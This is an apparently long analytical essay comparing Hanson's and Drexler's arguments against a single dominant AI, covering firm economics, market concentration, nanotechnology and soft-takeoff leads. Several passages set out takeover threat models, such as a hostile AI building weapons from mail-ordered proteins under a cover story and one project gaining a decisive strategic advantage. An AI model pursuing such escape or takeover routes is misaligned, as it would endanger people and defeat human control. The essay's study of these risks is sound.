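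Oliver Williamson, an American economist, later worked out which things are especially hard to buy. Suppose a carmaker wants an unusual part, and a supplier would need a $5 million machine that can't make anything else. Once the supplier has paid for the machine, the carmaker can demand a lower price, because nobody else wants the part. A contract might prevent this, but no contract covers everything that could happen. A cautious supplier may refuse to buy the machine, leaving the carmaker to make the part itself.

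Hanson summed up this research as finding that firms tend to do better making something in-house if it needs tight coordination with their core choices, or if it is hard to write a useful contract for it. Without such reasons to be big, smaller firms tend to be more efficient.

The same reasoning applies to a pair of AI tasks. Suppose a hospital wants to transcribe doctors' conversations with patients and then summarise them for the patients' records. Two companies can easily share this work if the transcription system produces ordinary text, because the hospital can compare a sample with the recordings and count the errors. It can put a maximum error rate in the contract and change suppliers if the system does badly.

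But the summaries might be better if the second system also knew where a patient hesitated or sounded worried. The two systems could learn to pass this information in long lists of numbers that no other product can read. The transcription system would then be like the carmaker's special machine. The hospital couldn't replace one system without retraining the other, and either supplier could use this to raise its price. Buying both from one company would probably be simpler.

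Suppose the separate systems cost 10 and 20 cents per conversation, and fixing problems between them costs another 5 cents. A combined system that costs 32 cents is cheaper than the separate systems, which cost 35 cents in total. If a standard format cuts the cost of fixing problems to 1 cent, the separate systems cost 31 cents and are cheaper. Neither difference is large enough for a task lump, and a frightening lump would have to include far more than two tasks.

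One weakness of Hanson's comparison is that firms and AI systems are different things. A company can own many separate programs, or rent a model that many other companies also use. Many of the costs that Coase and Williamson described come from bargaining between owners with different interests, and those costs don't arise between programs with the same owner. Their theory is therefore a better guide to how many companies will supply AI than to how many tasks each system will do.

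AI might also change how large a firm can grow and still be efficient. Head offices leave many decisions to local managers, who know things that nobody has written down, such as which customers always pay late. If AI can collect and use this knowledge centrally, very large firms may work better than they used to. But AI could also make it much cheaper to find suppliers and agree on contracts, which would help small firms.

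*Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) describes "sandbox economies", linked digital markets where AI agents trade with one another. If agents can buy even tiny services at almost no cost, there will be less reason to do everything in one system. But these agents could make thousands of decisions in an instant, so people often couldn't supervise the trades as they happened, and the paper argues that safeguards have to be in place beforehand.

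### Why one system might do better

The critics Hanson answered focused more on how AI systems learn than on contracts. Shah thought the main lesson of deep learning was that a system trained end to end usually outperforms one that people have divided into parts.

In end-to-end training, one system learns the whole job, from input to final output. If the developers of a speech translation app train its speech recogniser separately, the recogniser learns to get as many words right as possible, and treats "um" and "not" as equally important. If they train the whole app together, the recogniser can learn that missing "not" ruins the translation and missing "um" doesn't matter. Shah pointed out that end-to-end training had already beaten separate training in computer vision and language processing, and seemed to be doing so in robotics.

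Shah still expected services to come first, because systems made of parts need less computing power. Shah later argued that, for any particular task, a single system does better once it has enough data, computing power and model capacity, and that harder tasks need more of all three. Developers would therefore use systems made of parts for the hardest tasks of the day. By the time they replaced these with single systems, they would be attempting even harder tasks.

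Drexler replied that broad ability involves many different jobs, each with its own inputs and outputs. He expected few direct links between skills such as organic chemistry, ancient Greek and traffic planning, and so little reason to train them together. Shah suspected that these subjects look separate mainly because human minds are limited, but didn't know how to argue for this. A commenter suggested an experiment that would connect the inner layers of a network that plays a Mario game with those of one that translates Greek, train them, and see whether the connections become strong.

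Another commenter thought developers might not have to choose. A keyboard app, a translator and a program that sorts text could all use the same language service, and each could send back its errors to improve that service. Shah broadly agreed but expected the signals between the services to become harder for people to understand. The services would then be separate in name but would lose much of the safety that Drexler hoped to get from visible connections between them.

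Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, discussed the model with Drexler several times. In *Comments on CAIS* (2019), he was broadly sympathetic to the idea that services would replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before any single system could do nearly everything. But he thought powerful services would be hard to make safe individually, while weak ones would be hard to combine into something that could compete with a unified agent.

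Hanson used his own essay as an example of a task that doesn't divide easily. While writing it, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas. This impression came from conversations, essays and his wider knowledge, and it changed as he wrote. If one service understood the ideas and another wrote about them, it isn't clear what the first would send to the second. A summary would probably leave out details that turned out to matter only halfway through the essay.

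Ngo accepted that general AI would have parts, but he thought they would work best if training determined what they did and how they communicated, even if people couldn't understand the result. The human brain also has parts, but it would be odd to call each lobe a service, and having several lobes doesn't make a dangerous person any safer.

He also thought many services would need the same abilities. People use much the same memory, language and reasoning for most of their work. If a hundred services all need to understand language and make plans, it may be cheaper to build those abilities once, in a single system. That system would be even more useful if it could learn a new task as quickly as a person, because nobody would have to retrain it for each job.

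Ngo worried about the service that would coordinate the others, even if those stayed small. It would need broad knowledge of the world and might have to follow a complicated plan for a long time. He guessed that Drexler would propose dividing this job among smaller services too, but they would then have to compete with a single service that did the whole job.

The researcher Wei Dai raised a similar problem with services meant to keep AI safe. Shah had suggested a service that would predict how disruptive a new technology might be. Wei Dai doubted that a narrow system could learn to do this, because history provides few examples and the next technology may be quite unlike them. A system that could reason well about any new technology might make these predictions, but it could probably replace many of the narrow services too.

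In *Drexler on AI Risk* (2019), Peter McCluskey, who found Drexler's case only partly convincing, imagined using AI to cure cancer. Drexler wanted people to break this goal into narrower ones, with help from AI, and check that each was acceptable. McCluskey thought this might delay a cure by hours or by months, compared with an agent that handled everything itself. He expected most people to accept such a delay for safety, but found the example "close enough to be unsettling".

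Delay could matter more in a war. A commenter on Drexler's 2023 essay argued that a single agent with the whole battlefield in view could react faster than a collection of services. Another replied that officers would prefer large numbers of cheap drones to the smartest possible robot dog. But if one side's agent did react faster, the other side would have a strong reason to build one too.

### Does structure mean separate services?

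Programmers usually divide a large program into modules so that different people can write, test and replace them. McCluskey thought modularity mattered less in machine learning, where training replaces much of the programming. But he noted that an AI product contains a lot of ordinary software, and quoted a 2015 Google paper saying that machine learning makes up only a small part of the code in real systems.

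Hanson called it a "vast exaggeration" to conclude that future systems would have little internal structure. He wrote that even the best machine learning systems of 2019 had plenty of structure, and that systems that did much more would need much more of it. He compared people who expected otherwise to beginners who overestimate how easily they could write a large program without organising it.

He was right that AI products have a lot of structure. A modern assistant may combine a language model with a search engine, a database and separate programs that check what it is allowed to do. But a product with many parts can still be hard to divide among suppliers. Desktop computers and phones both have many components, but a desktop's memory is much easier to replace. Google's translation network is more like the phone, because its thousands of experts were trained together.

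Hanson's reply therefore doesn't really answer Ngo, who had already said that general AI might be modular. Hanson would have to show that separately built parts can work together about as well as parts trained together. Software offers some evidence that they can, because programmers have built very large systems out of parts written by strangers. But those programmers could agree in advance on what each part should do, and Ngo argued that people may not know the best way to divide up thinking.

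McCluskey proposed a test with self-driving cars. He expected the main driving software to contain more than ten independently trained modules if Drexler was right about modularity, and fewer if Drexler was wrong. He couldn't find out the number. The prediction is usefully specific, but the result would mostly be evidence about driving software. A single large network that drives a car still can't do a company's accounts, and one company could train 20 modules for a car without letting any other supplier take part.

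### One model, many jobs

Since 2019, language models have provided a much broader test. Drexler admitted in 2023 that he had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, but language models showed that one general technology could provide many services. He also thought they might make general agents easier to build than he had expected.

But Drexler saw a way to keep the services model. Developers can give a general model a limited job by training it a little more or just giving it instructions, so general ability makes specialisation easier. He expected the most advanced products to keep using several models, even for work that mostly involves language. The services that deal with people would interpret their requests, coordinate other models, and gradually come to do the work of well-behaved general agents.

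Costs help explain why companies build general models. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, divide them into the costs of pre-training a model, adapting it to a particular field, and answering requests. Pre-training has a high fixed cost. For Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023, the computing power alone cost an estimated $130 million. Adaptation costs much less, and answering each request costs very little.

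A model that can be used in many fields gives its owner economies of scope, which are savings from making different products together. If these savings are very large, the tasks form a lump.

Suppose it costs F = $1 billion to pre-train a general model and a = $1 million to adapt it to each task, while a separate system for each task would cost S = $20 million. The general model is cheaper when the number of tasks is greater than F / (S − a), which in this case means at least 53 tasks.

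| Number of tasks | Cost of separate systems | Cost of one general model, adapted to each task |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $200 million | $1.01 billion |
| 53 | $1.06 billion | $1.053 billion |
| 1,000 | $20 billion | $2 billion |

The general model wastes money if it is used for only ten tasks, but for a thousand it costs a tenth as much as separate systems. This assumes that the adapted model does each job as well as a system built for it, which isn't always true. But companies already sell single models that edit text, plan holidays, find errors in computer code and answer questions about health. The large task lumps that critics describe seem to exist in training.

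Smaller models can be cheaper to run, because a large model uses more computing power to answer a request than a small model that does only one job. Suppose it costs $1 million to make a small translation model, and each page costs a tenth of a cent less to translate than with a large model. The small model pays for itself after a billion pages, which a search engine might well translate but a law firm won't.

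Small models therefore suit simple work that people need constantly, while large ones suit work that is rare, varied or difficult. Some companies use both. IBM, for example, rented larger models from OpenAI when its clients' applications needed them (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026, *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*).

A specialised model may still depend on a general one. If ten companies adapt the same model for ten different jobs, a flaw in the original could affect all ten. Drexler wanted services to check one another's work, which is less reliable if they share the same flaws but can still help. One commenter found that GPT-4 could spot rule-breaking in its own output when it checked that output in a separate session, without seeing the original request. The commenter thought a model from a different company would do this even better.

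It is also unclear whether a million copies of one model are one system or a million. In a 2023 discussion of Drexler's report, one reader argued that the copies of GPT-4 were closer to a single agent than people would have expected from Drexler's model. The reader said that the copies had the same memories and much the same values, and little reason to split into rival factions. Another reader replied that the copies were just the kind of service Drexler had described, because each did a limited job for its user and they weren't working together towards any long-term goal.

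The disagreement matters more when copies of a model work together. Suppose a customer asks an AI company to rebuild a large program. One copy might plan the work, 50 others might write the code, and 20 more might test it. Each copy has a small job, but the customer has bought one large service. Dividing the work among many agents makes each part easier to inspect, but someone still has to check the overall aim of the work.

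The critics seem to have been right about how companies would build the best AI, and Drexler was partly right about how people would use it. As he expected, people mostly use general models through services that do limited tasks. But many of those services run on the same few models, and their tasks can grow larger.

### How many companies supply the models?

A general model can be very efficient without making its owner a monopolist, because other companies can build general models too. When Korinek and Vipra first circulated their paper in September 2023, GPT-4 was well ahead of its rivals. At the end of that year, OpenAI and Microsoft, which used OpenAI's models in its own products, together had 69% of the generative AI market. By November 2024, 16 laboratories had models that ranked above the original GPT-4 in a popular comparison based on users' votes.

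Elon Musk's xAI reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. Competition was so fierce that many observers thought the leading labs' prices barely covered the cost of running their models. As Hanson might have expected, large savings from scale and scope had not kept rivals out.

Korinek and Vipra still worried that the market might become more concentrated. Spending on computing power for the most advanced systems had been growing about threefold a year. At that rate, the cost of a training run would rise from $130 million to $3.8 billion in three years, and fewer companies can afford to compete as this fixed cost rises. The chip market was already far more concentrated. According to one estimate from early 2024, Nvidia had 98% of the market for data-centre graphics processors.

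Smaller suppliers may do better further from the frontier. In an earlier draft, *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2024), Korinek and Vipra expected the market for the most capable models to tend towards concentration, with intense competition among the rest. A 2025 Princeton University summary of a talk by Korinek similarly describes a layer of basic language models with a more competitive layer of customised technology built on it. Drexler's many separate services could flourish in the customised layer while a few companies controlled the basic models.

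Cen and colleagues looked for newer evidence in more than 13,000 public documents, such as news reports and company announcements, from November 2022 to October 2026. They used a language model to extract relationships between organisations, including investments, partnerships and sales. The resulting network supports Hanson's and Drexler's picture in one respect, because companies get data, models and computing power from many suppliers instead of making everything themselves.

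The top 10% of companies have about 80% of the relationships. Cen and colleagues also calculated the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a standard measure of market concentration, by squaring each company's share of the relationships and adding up the results. If four companies have equal shares, the index is 4 × 0.25², or 0.25. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same concentration, which is 4 in this example.

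| Type of relationship | Companies in the network | Equal-sized companies that would give the same concentration |
|---|---|---|
| All types | 3,677 | 51 |
| Data | 559 | 38 |
| Models | 1,204 | 28 |
| Chips and computing power | 740 | 18 |

These figures count relationships in public documents, not sales, so a $10 billion contract can count the same as a small partnership. Cen and colleagues thought concentration would probably be higher if measured by revenue. They began their search with 36 developers of large models, so the data covers those companies and their partners best.

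They concluded that concentration was rising even as more companies joined the network. The share held by the top 10% fell during 2023 but has mostly grown since. However, the number of equal-sized companies in the calculation also tended to rise, so the network isn't simply becoming concentrated in fewer companies. More companies seem to have become important, while a growing number of small ones have only a few relationships each.

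Some relationships fall between making and buying. Microsoft has invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI and uses its models, but it also develops its own. Scale AI, which prepares training data, has worked for Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta, so even the largest developers have bought part of the training process from outside. In 2025 Meta made a $14 billion deal with Scale AI. Under Williamson's theory, this might worry Scale AI's other customers because they would be relying on a supplier with close ties to a competitor.

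*Distinguishing ways AI can be "concentrated"* separates who develops the best models from who runs them and who decides what they do. A few companies might develop all the leading models but license them to hundreds of others, whose customers choose the tasks. The essay argues that development is already becoming concentrated and the business of running models is consolidating, but that millions of users still have a lot of control.

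A commenter objected that this control might not last, because a company that develops and runs the best models can cut everyone else off. The essay's author compared AI to rented computer servers. Amazon could in theory take back all its servers, but it depends on its customers' money, and doing so would break its contracts. These are good reasons for a company not to cut off its customers in ordinary times, but they are less reassuring if the company could gain more from using the models itself than from renting them out.

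### Keeping suppliers small

Hanson thought that anyone who feared large AI suppliers should start with the laws and policies that already help technology firms grow. He gave four examples: incentives to form patent pools, the fixed costs of regulation, taxes and rules on deals between firms but not within them, and the lack of "common carrier" rules in new network industries.

Fixed costs are easier for large firms to bear. If complying with a regulation costs $1 million a year, a company with $10 million in revenue spends 10% of its revenue on compliance, while a company with $10 billion spends 0.01%. Taxes on deals between firms can also favor large firms. If a company can buy an AI service for $100 or provide it in-house for $105, a 10% tax on the purchase raises the price to $110, so the company will provide the service itself, even though the outside supplier is more efficient.

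Companies in a patent pool share their patents with one another, which can put a newcomer with few patents at a disadvantage. A common carrier, such as a railway, has to serve all customers on similar terms. If this rule applied to AI, the owner of a leading model might have to offer it to competing app developers on the same terms it gives its own products.

Most of these changes would do little to reduce the cost of training a general model, which is now one of the main reasons AI companies are large. A common carrier rule wouldn't reduce that cost either, but it could let many small firms build services on a model that only a few large ones can afford to train. It might also make dangerous models harder to contain, if their owners had to serve almost anyone who could pay.

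## Do Hanson and Drexler reject a single dominant system for the same reasons?

Neither Hanson nor Drexler expects one AI system to take over a world that is helpless against it. But their reasons differ, and a reader could accept either argument and reject the other.

Hanson's argument runs roughly like this:

1. An AI system needs thousands of improvements to become good at most tasks.
2. People all over the world make these improvements, and they sell, share or copy many of them.
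3. A single project does only a tiny part of the world's research.
4. One project therefore can't improve faster than everyone else put together.

Drexler argues something like this:

1. People will have powerful AI services, or could easily have them, before anyone builds an equally powerful AGI agent.
2. The world's combined AI capacity will be greater than that of any one system.
3. People can use that capacity to build defences in advance.
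4. An AGI agent that turns against people therefore need not win.

Hanson forecasts that a small project is very unlikely to take over the world, whether or not anyone prepares for it. Drexler's conclusion is about what people could achieve if they prepared, so it gives little reassurance if they have powerful AI services but use them all for other purposes, such as advertising.

Hanson's argument is also about projects, while Drexler's is about agents. Suppose a company that does half of the world's AI research loses control of an agent. Hanson's argument doesn't apply, because the company isn't small. Drexler's might, if other AI systems can contain the agent. Suppose instead that a small company tries to overtake the world with a secret collection of narrow programs. Hanson has reasons to think it will fail, but Drexler's argument doesn't cover this case because there is no agent.

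Drexler also considered a case in which powerful services don't come first, and researchers are about to build systems that could create excellent AI but that nobody understands or trusts. As one example of a way out, rather than a recipe, he suggested going back to earlier, safer versions and making their successors compete to write the shortest program that could still learn a wide range of tasks. If two programs learn equally well, and one is longer because it contains facts about its developers, the shorter one wins. The winning program should contain almost no information about the world, so it would have nothing to base a dangerous plan on. Researchers could then train it for particular jobs.

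### A world that prepares first

Drexler thought people facing a dangerous AI system would have other systems of similar ability to help them. Anyone who can run an AI program once can usually run it many times, train the copies on different data and give them different jobs. He therefore considered it unrealistic to imagine, as many stories about dangerous AI do, one brilliant system in a box trying to talk people into letting it out, because most of the world's AI would be outside the box.

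Greater total capacity is not enough to stop a hostile agent. Suppose the agent controls 1% of the world's AI capacity. Everyone else has 99 times as much, but if they use only 0.5% of the world's capacity for defence, the agent has twice as much as the defenders. Attacking may also be easier than defending. If it takes 20 units of defence to stop one unit of attack, the defenders need to use 20% of the world's capacity to stop the agent.

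Drexler proposed building defences before a dangerous agent existed. AI systems would compete as attackers and defenders in simulations that made attacks easier than they would be in reality. The designers would work out how many more resources the defenders needed to win comfortably even under those conditions, then build defences on that scale.

The defenders would also need to track what untrusted groups could physically do. If inspectors know that a factory can make at most 1,000 drones a month, the defenders can prepare for that many. Without inspections, the defenders may have to shut the factory down. Drexler hoped that good information and careful design would allow mild restrictions.

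He was optimistic about preventing hacking because some operating systems already came with mathematical proofs of security. But a proof covers only the specified properties, so it won't stop an attacker who persuades an employee to hand over a password.

Drexler's plan requires far more cooperation than Hanson's argument does. In 2018 Hanson wrote that preventing a world of many similar AI systems from drifting away from human values would take strong global governance, which he thought was unlikely any time soon. Drexler's defences would need something like that governance, because somebody has to carry out the surveillance and enforce the limits. Drexler wanted these services to be impartial and purely defensive, but acknowledged that his sketch left open what laws they would enforce and how powerful countries might accept them. An organisation that could watch every dangerous group and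 stop it by force would itself nearly have a decisive strategic advantage.

Drexler still preferred this to a well-meaning AGI agent that takes control of the world and runs it according to human values. He didn't think people could agree on how to define those values, or would trust any system to act on them. Powerful countries might also attack the project before it succeeded.

### Supercapabilities and superpowers

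In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom discussed "superpowers" that an AI might have in areas such as hacking, strategic planning and technology development. He said an agent has a superpower only if its abilities in that area are well beyond those of the rest of civilisation combined, so at most one agent can have a particular superpower at a time.

Drexler used the word "supercapability" for an ability that is enormous by present standards, no matter how many systems have it. In 1940, a modern laptop would have been by far the fastest calculator in the world, and a country that had the only one could have used it to break its enemies' codes. Now that every country has laptops, none can dominate the others with them, so the same capabilities no longer amount to a superpower.

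Drexler argues that any superintelligent system will have supercapabilities, but that whether it has a superpower depends on what capabilities others have. Hanson made nearly the same point when he said that every AI team would benefit from the speed of computers and from code that can modify itself. Their arguments are probably most alike here.

The distinction doesn't rule out superpowers, and Drexler didn't claim that it did. It also leaves out serious dangers, since an agent could do terrible harm without being stronger than the rest of the world combined.

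Two organisations could have superpowers in different areas. If one is far ahead in chip design and another in writing software, each may need the other's products. Drexler suggested that governments might want to divide complementary abilities among organisations so that the organisations depend on one another and can see more of what the others are doing. But he also saw a case for concentrating AI in fewer places, where it might be easier to control.

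### A leader without an agent

Drexler accepted a possibility that Hanson had argued against for years. He wrote that using AI to speed up AI research could put the leading group far ahead of the second, and that its advantage could be decisive, if progress became very fast and the group kept its best tools to itself. He thought automated research was also compatible with many independent groups, so his model doesn't favour either outcome.

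The first outcome is very similar to Hanson's UberTool story. Suppose a company has one AI service that writes code, another that designs experiments and a third that checks the results. The company doesn't sell these services, and its employees decide what to work on. Each service has a limited job and no plans of its own, but the company could still use them to get far ahead of everyone else.

Drexler expected people to stay in charge of such an organisation. He didn't think competition would force them to hand strategic decisions to AI, even if events moved very quickly. Governments spend years planning how to respond to a nuclear attack, even though the response itself would be very fast. Similarly, AI could prepare several excellent options, and a leader could quickly choose one. If he was right, people rather than an AI system would hold any decisive advantage, but this might still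 worry people outside the organisation.

Hanson's objections to UberTool apply just as well to this company. It depends on suppliers, its ideas may leak, and it gives up the money it could make by selling its tools. Drexler's model includes no such argument, so anyone who wants to rule out a dominant company as well as a dominant agent has to take one from Hanson.

### Four possible worlds

If innovation lumps and task lumps can each be small or large, there are four combinations. An example of what might happen in each makes the difference easier to see.

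| | Small task lumps | Large task lumps |
|---|---|---|
| Small innovation lumps | A market of services: hundreds of companies sell translation, design and other services, and buy from one another. | Many rival general agents: 20 companies each sell an agent that can do almost any office job, and all the agents are about equally good. |
| Large innovation lumps | One company owns all the narrow services: a secret training method makes its 500 separate products better than anyone else's. | One dominant agent: a company uses its secret method to build a single system that does everything, and no rival comes close. |

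Hanson's and Drexler's arguments can look the same because both count against a single dominant agent, but they make different claims. Hanson argues against large lumps in innovation, so he could be right even in a world of 20 rival general agents. Drexler's case for services is strongest if task lumps are small, and it could hold even if one company owned all the services.

Someone who finds both arguments fairly convincing might want to combine them. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a large enough innovation lump and a 50% chance of a large enough task lump. If these are independent, the chance of both is 10%.

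But one discovery could produce both. Suppose researchers find a way for a single system to learn any job from a few examples. This would be a huge innovation and would also make it cheaper to use one system for everything. If every large innovation were like this, the chance of getting both would be 20%. A discovery could instead make separate systems much easier to connect, which would lower the chance below 10%.

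The table leaves out leakage. Google published the transformer, so that very large innovation led to several rival general models instead of one. Large lumps of both kinds can therefore still lead to many competitors.

### Markets inside a computer

Hanson and Drexler both ask what other AI will exist when a very powerful system appears, and both look for answers in how people organise software and businesses. In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, Hanson traced Drexler's model to Drexler's work with the computer scientist Mark Miller in the 1980s.

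In *Markets and Computation*, Miller and Drexler (1988) proposed agoric systems, named after the Greek word for a marketplace, in which programs would buy and sell services. The owners of memory and processors would charge programs, which would pass these costs on to their own customers, perhaps adding a royalty for their authors. Agoric, a software company that has republished the work, lists a companion paper on auctions for processor time and storage space.

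Suppose a program that looks up customers' addresses can store them in two ways. One uses ten units of memory and one unit of processor time, while the other uses two units of memory and five of processor time. If every unit costs one cent, the first method costs 11 cents and the second costs 7, so the program uses the second. If the price of processor time rises to four cents, the first costs 14 cents and the second costs 22, so the program switches to the first. It can do this without information about why processor time became more expensive and without instructions from a central program.

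Miller and Drexler took this idea from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that prices let people respond to things that only others know. They thought large computer networks would soon be too complicated for any central program to manage well.

Miller and Drexler also used Coase's theory of the firm, three decades before Hanson complained that people who worry about AI were ignoring this kind of economics. Very small programs would spend more on negotiation and bookkeeping than they gained from trade, so it would make sense to group them into something like firms. They expected "islands of central direction in a sea of trade". Drexler had therefore long accepted that some tasks belong together, and he disagrees with his critics about how many.

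The paper contains an early version of his idea of general intelligence. It argues that human society is the most intelligent known system, because no individual could do what the computer industry does. Society as a whole typically has no goals, but people can judge its intelligence by how well it achieves the goals that individuals set. Comprehensive AI services would be intelligent in much the same way.

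Hanson suggested something similar in "Dreams of Autarky", a 1999 essay that he quoted in his debate with Yudkowsky. He thought software might slowly and collectively become much smarter than people, long before anyone bothered to build a single module that could pass for a person in conversation. This is closer to Drexler's model than to Hanson's better-known argument about the size of innovations.

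Hanson expected leaks to keep projects from getting far ahead of one another, but in the agoric papers, Miller and Drexler wanted to make software harder to steal. In their market, customers would pay to use a program without getting a copy of it. A large service might also have parts that belonged to different owners and ran on many machines, which would make it hard to steal.

They expected the knowledge behind a service to spread eventually, but wanted its creators to profit from it first. A market of services can therefore give everyone access to an innovation's results while slowing the spread of the innovation itself. This works well for customers until the owner stops selling and keeps the service for itself. Customers then lose access and may not know how to build their own.

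Hanson's and Drexler's arguments also share a weakness, because what is true of human economies may not be true of AI. *Markets and Computation* points out that a computer can copy a specialised worker almost instantly and can prevent rule-breaking that a court could only punish. Miller and Drexler warned that a form of organisation might fail among people but succeed among programs, or the other way round. The poor record of central planning in human economies is therefore only weak evidence that one large AI system would do badly.

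Both men's arguments also depend on people trading more than they fight. Hanson acknowledged in 2008 that one group might make the last big breakthrough in brain emulation after the computers needed to run emulations had become much cheaper than human workers. That group could become enormously rich, and if it believed it was in a total war, it might use its wealth to gain an overwhelming military advantage. He worried that talk of such wars could help cause them, because each side would refuse to share if it expected the others to refuse.

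### The nanotechnology argument

Hanson had earlier criticised Drexler's ideas about nanotechnology, or building things with molecular precision. He thought Drexler was making the same mistake as people who believed in a local explosion.

Hanson's "Dreams of Autarky" is about the habit of imagining futures where small groups or machines can do nearly everything for themselves. His examples included space colonies that hardly trade with Earth, Drexler's highly self-sufficient factories, and a small group that takes over the world with its own discoveries. He thought people underestimated how much they depended on trade. Besides controlling atoms precisely, a factory of the kind Drexler imagined would have to check its products, manage its waste and recover from its errors, all without human workers.

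In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, Drexler described "replicating assemblers", machines that could build many things, including copies of themselves. He warned that a state that developed them first could quickly build a decisive military force. Foresight Institute's *Policy and Prospects*, a chapter from a later book that Drexler co-wrote, describes a race in which Japan is ahead of Europe and the United States. In this scenario, military strategists on all sides play out possible wars, and the longer they look, the more strategies they find for a side with better technology. So Drexler worried about decisive leads long before he wrote that one company might get far ahead in AI.

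Drexler's picture of nanotechnology later changed in much the same way as his picture of AI. Peter McCluskey, whom Hanson quoted in his response to Drexler, noted that Drexler's later designs used nanofactories instead of tiny robots that copied themselves. In both the nanofactory designs and the AI services model, a larger production system makes the new machines, instead of each machine copying or recursively improving itself. But one country could still own all the nanofactories, just as one company could own all the AI services.

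In *Social Implications of Nanotech*, Hanson (2003) separated two assumptions that people often combined. The first was that manufacturing with atomic precision would become cheap, and the second was that general-purpose factories would replace most specialised ones, as general-purpose computers had replaced most specialised signal-processing machines. This is like the difference between innovation lumps and task lumps. A breakthrough in precision might improve thousands of specialised factories without making it sensible to combine them.

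In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky asked why nobody had used computers to take over the world. Part of his answer was that a software company depends on other companies for its chips and electricity and can't improve those things itself. A group with advanced nanotechnology could make its own computers and solar cells, so it would keep more of the benefit from each improvement.

Yudkowsky didn't think this would necessarily let one group win. A group with machines that can copy themselves would still need time to design weapons. Self-replication might also arrive gradually, with machines that make half of their own parts, then 90%, then 99%. By the time one country's machines could make all of their parts, other countries' machines might make nearly all of theirs. He thought this gradual path was possible mainly because designing and testing complicated products would still take a lot of work.

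Hanson replied that a fully automated factory doesn't have to make everything itself. Several groups could each automate one part of production and send what they make to one another. In "Whither Manufacturing?", a post from December 2008, he explained that the best place to make something depends on factors such as transport costs, politics and how quickly a factory can adapt to change. Nanotechnology would affect some of these, but he saw no reason to assume that it would make all production local.

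Yudkowsky pointed out that sending information was already extremely cheap, yet an ordinary computer still did most of its own work instead of sending it to distant specialised processors. Today, by contrast, most people who use large AI models send their requests to specialised chips in distant data centres. This has made users more dependent on others, as Hanson might have expected, but many depend on the same few companies.

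Where goods are made also affects how easily a hostile AI could arm itself. Hanson argued that if manufacturing depended on many suppliers, an AI would find it harder to build what it needed in secret. Yudkowsky thought it could make up a cover story, order a few proteins by mail and use them to start building its own molecular factories. Hanson found it hard to believe that a week-old system could use a few proteins to build an industry more powerful than the rest of the world. Drexler's preparations would make such a plan even harder to carry out, since protein makers could use their own AI to look for suspicious orders.

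Yudkowsky thought the outcome of a technological race would depend on how steep the technology was. If it is smooth enough, nobody dominates even if everyone keeps secrets. If it is steeper, the leader can dominate unless the competitors share what they learn, and if it is steep enough, one of them may be able to take over even after sharing. He thought sharing could probably prevent domination in nanotechnology but not in AI. Drexler's warning about private tools suggests that whether someone dominates AI could also depend on sharing. Hanson replied to Yudkowsky that any large new technology can look like a winner-take-all contest if people expect others to treat it as one, and that he had not yet seen a good argument that AI was steeper than everything before it.

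## Could small steps still give one project a decisive lead?

Even if every innovation is small, one project will usually be a little ahead of the others. The leading AI laboratories have stayed within months of one another. That gap would hardly matter in most industries, but it could matter a great deal if a few months brought as much change as a few decades used to.

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) used this point against people who thought gradual progress ruled out a dominant project. He accepted their forecast, from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, that AI would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He still thought there was at least a 30% chance that a single project, or a single AI, would become able to take over the world.

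Kokotajlo's evidence came from the history of war. By 1860, iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete, and newer ships soon made those steamships obsolete too. He thought that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier. If everything moves 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of about four months to three years should be worth as much as a 30-year lead was then.

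No country got 30 years ahead during the Industrial Revolution. England passed laws to keep its machines from spreading abroad, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out the blueprints. Kokotajlo expected an AI company to guard its secrets better, because it has far fewer people to watch than a whole economy and needs secrecy for a much shorter time. The Soviet Union had spies inside the American atomic bomb project and still took four years longer than the United States to build a bomb.

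### What is six months worth?

If everyone's AI capacity doubles every T years, a lead of L years gives a project L extra years of growth, and so 2^(L/T) times the capacity it would otherwise have. The table shows the effect of a six-month lead on a project that would otherwise have 1% or 10% of the world's AI capacity.

| Time for capacity to double | Effect of a six-month lead | Size compared with everyone else combined, starting from 1% | Starting from 10% |
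|---|---|---|---|
| 15 years | 1.02 times as large | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 1 year | 1.4 times | 0.014 | 0.16 |
| 3 months | 4 times | 0.04 | 0.44 |
| 1 month | 64 times | 0.65 | 7.1 |

So the same six months can make almost no difference or a large one. The project's starting share also matters. Even when capacity doubles every month, the 1% project has only about two-thirds as much capacity as everyone else combined, while the 10% project has seven times as much.

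This could happen without a large innovation, but only if nothing leaks and the lead stays at six months while growth speeds up.

### Kokotajlo's correction

Kokotajlo later decided that his argument had a serious flaw. He explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage) that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time.

If a project has 100 secret ideas, rivals who find 200 ideas a year need six months to catch up. If the rivals start finding ideas ten times as fast, they need 18 days. To stay six months ahead, the project would then need 1,000 secret ideas.

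When capacity doubles every 15 years, a project with a six-month lead is only 2.3% larger than it would be without that lead. If it stays 2.3% larger while the doubling time falls to a month, its lead shrinks to one day.

The leading project can keep its lead in time if each project learns only from its own work. Kokotajlo compared this to two identical cars accelerating on a motorway slip road, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If the leading project gets 90% of its new ideas from public research, though, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars. The leader may gain a little distance, but its lead in time shrinks greatly.

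Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead throughout a gradual takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the 20th century. He told a commenter that his corrected argument pointed to nearly the opposite conclusion. He still thought a company could probably gain a decisive advantage if it did 30% of the important research at the start. Such a company might not have to defeat a government, because it could gain control of one through lobbying.

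This brings the argument back to Hanson's question about how much of a project's progress depends on what everyone else is doing.

### Could a country or a company outgrow everyone else?

The research organisation Forethought reached a similar conclusion about countries. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) assumes that once AI can do all kinds of work, a country can turn its output into more workers, who produce more output. Larger economies then grow faster. If a country starts with output Y₀, its output after t years is:

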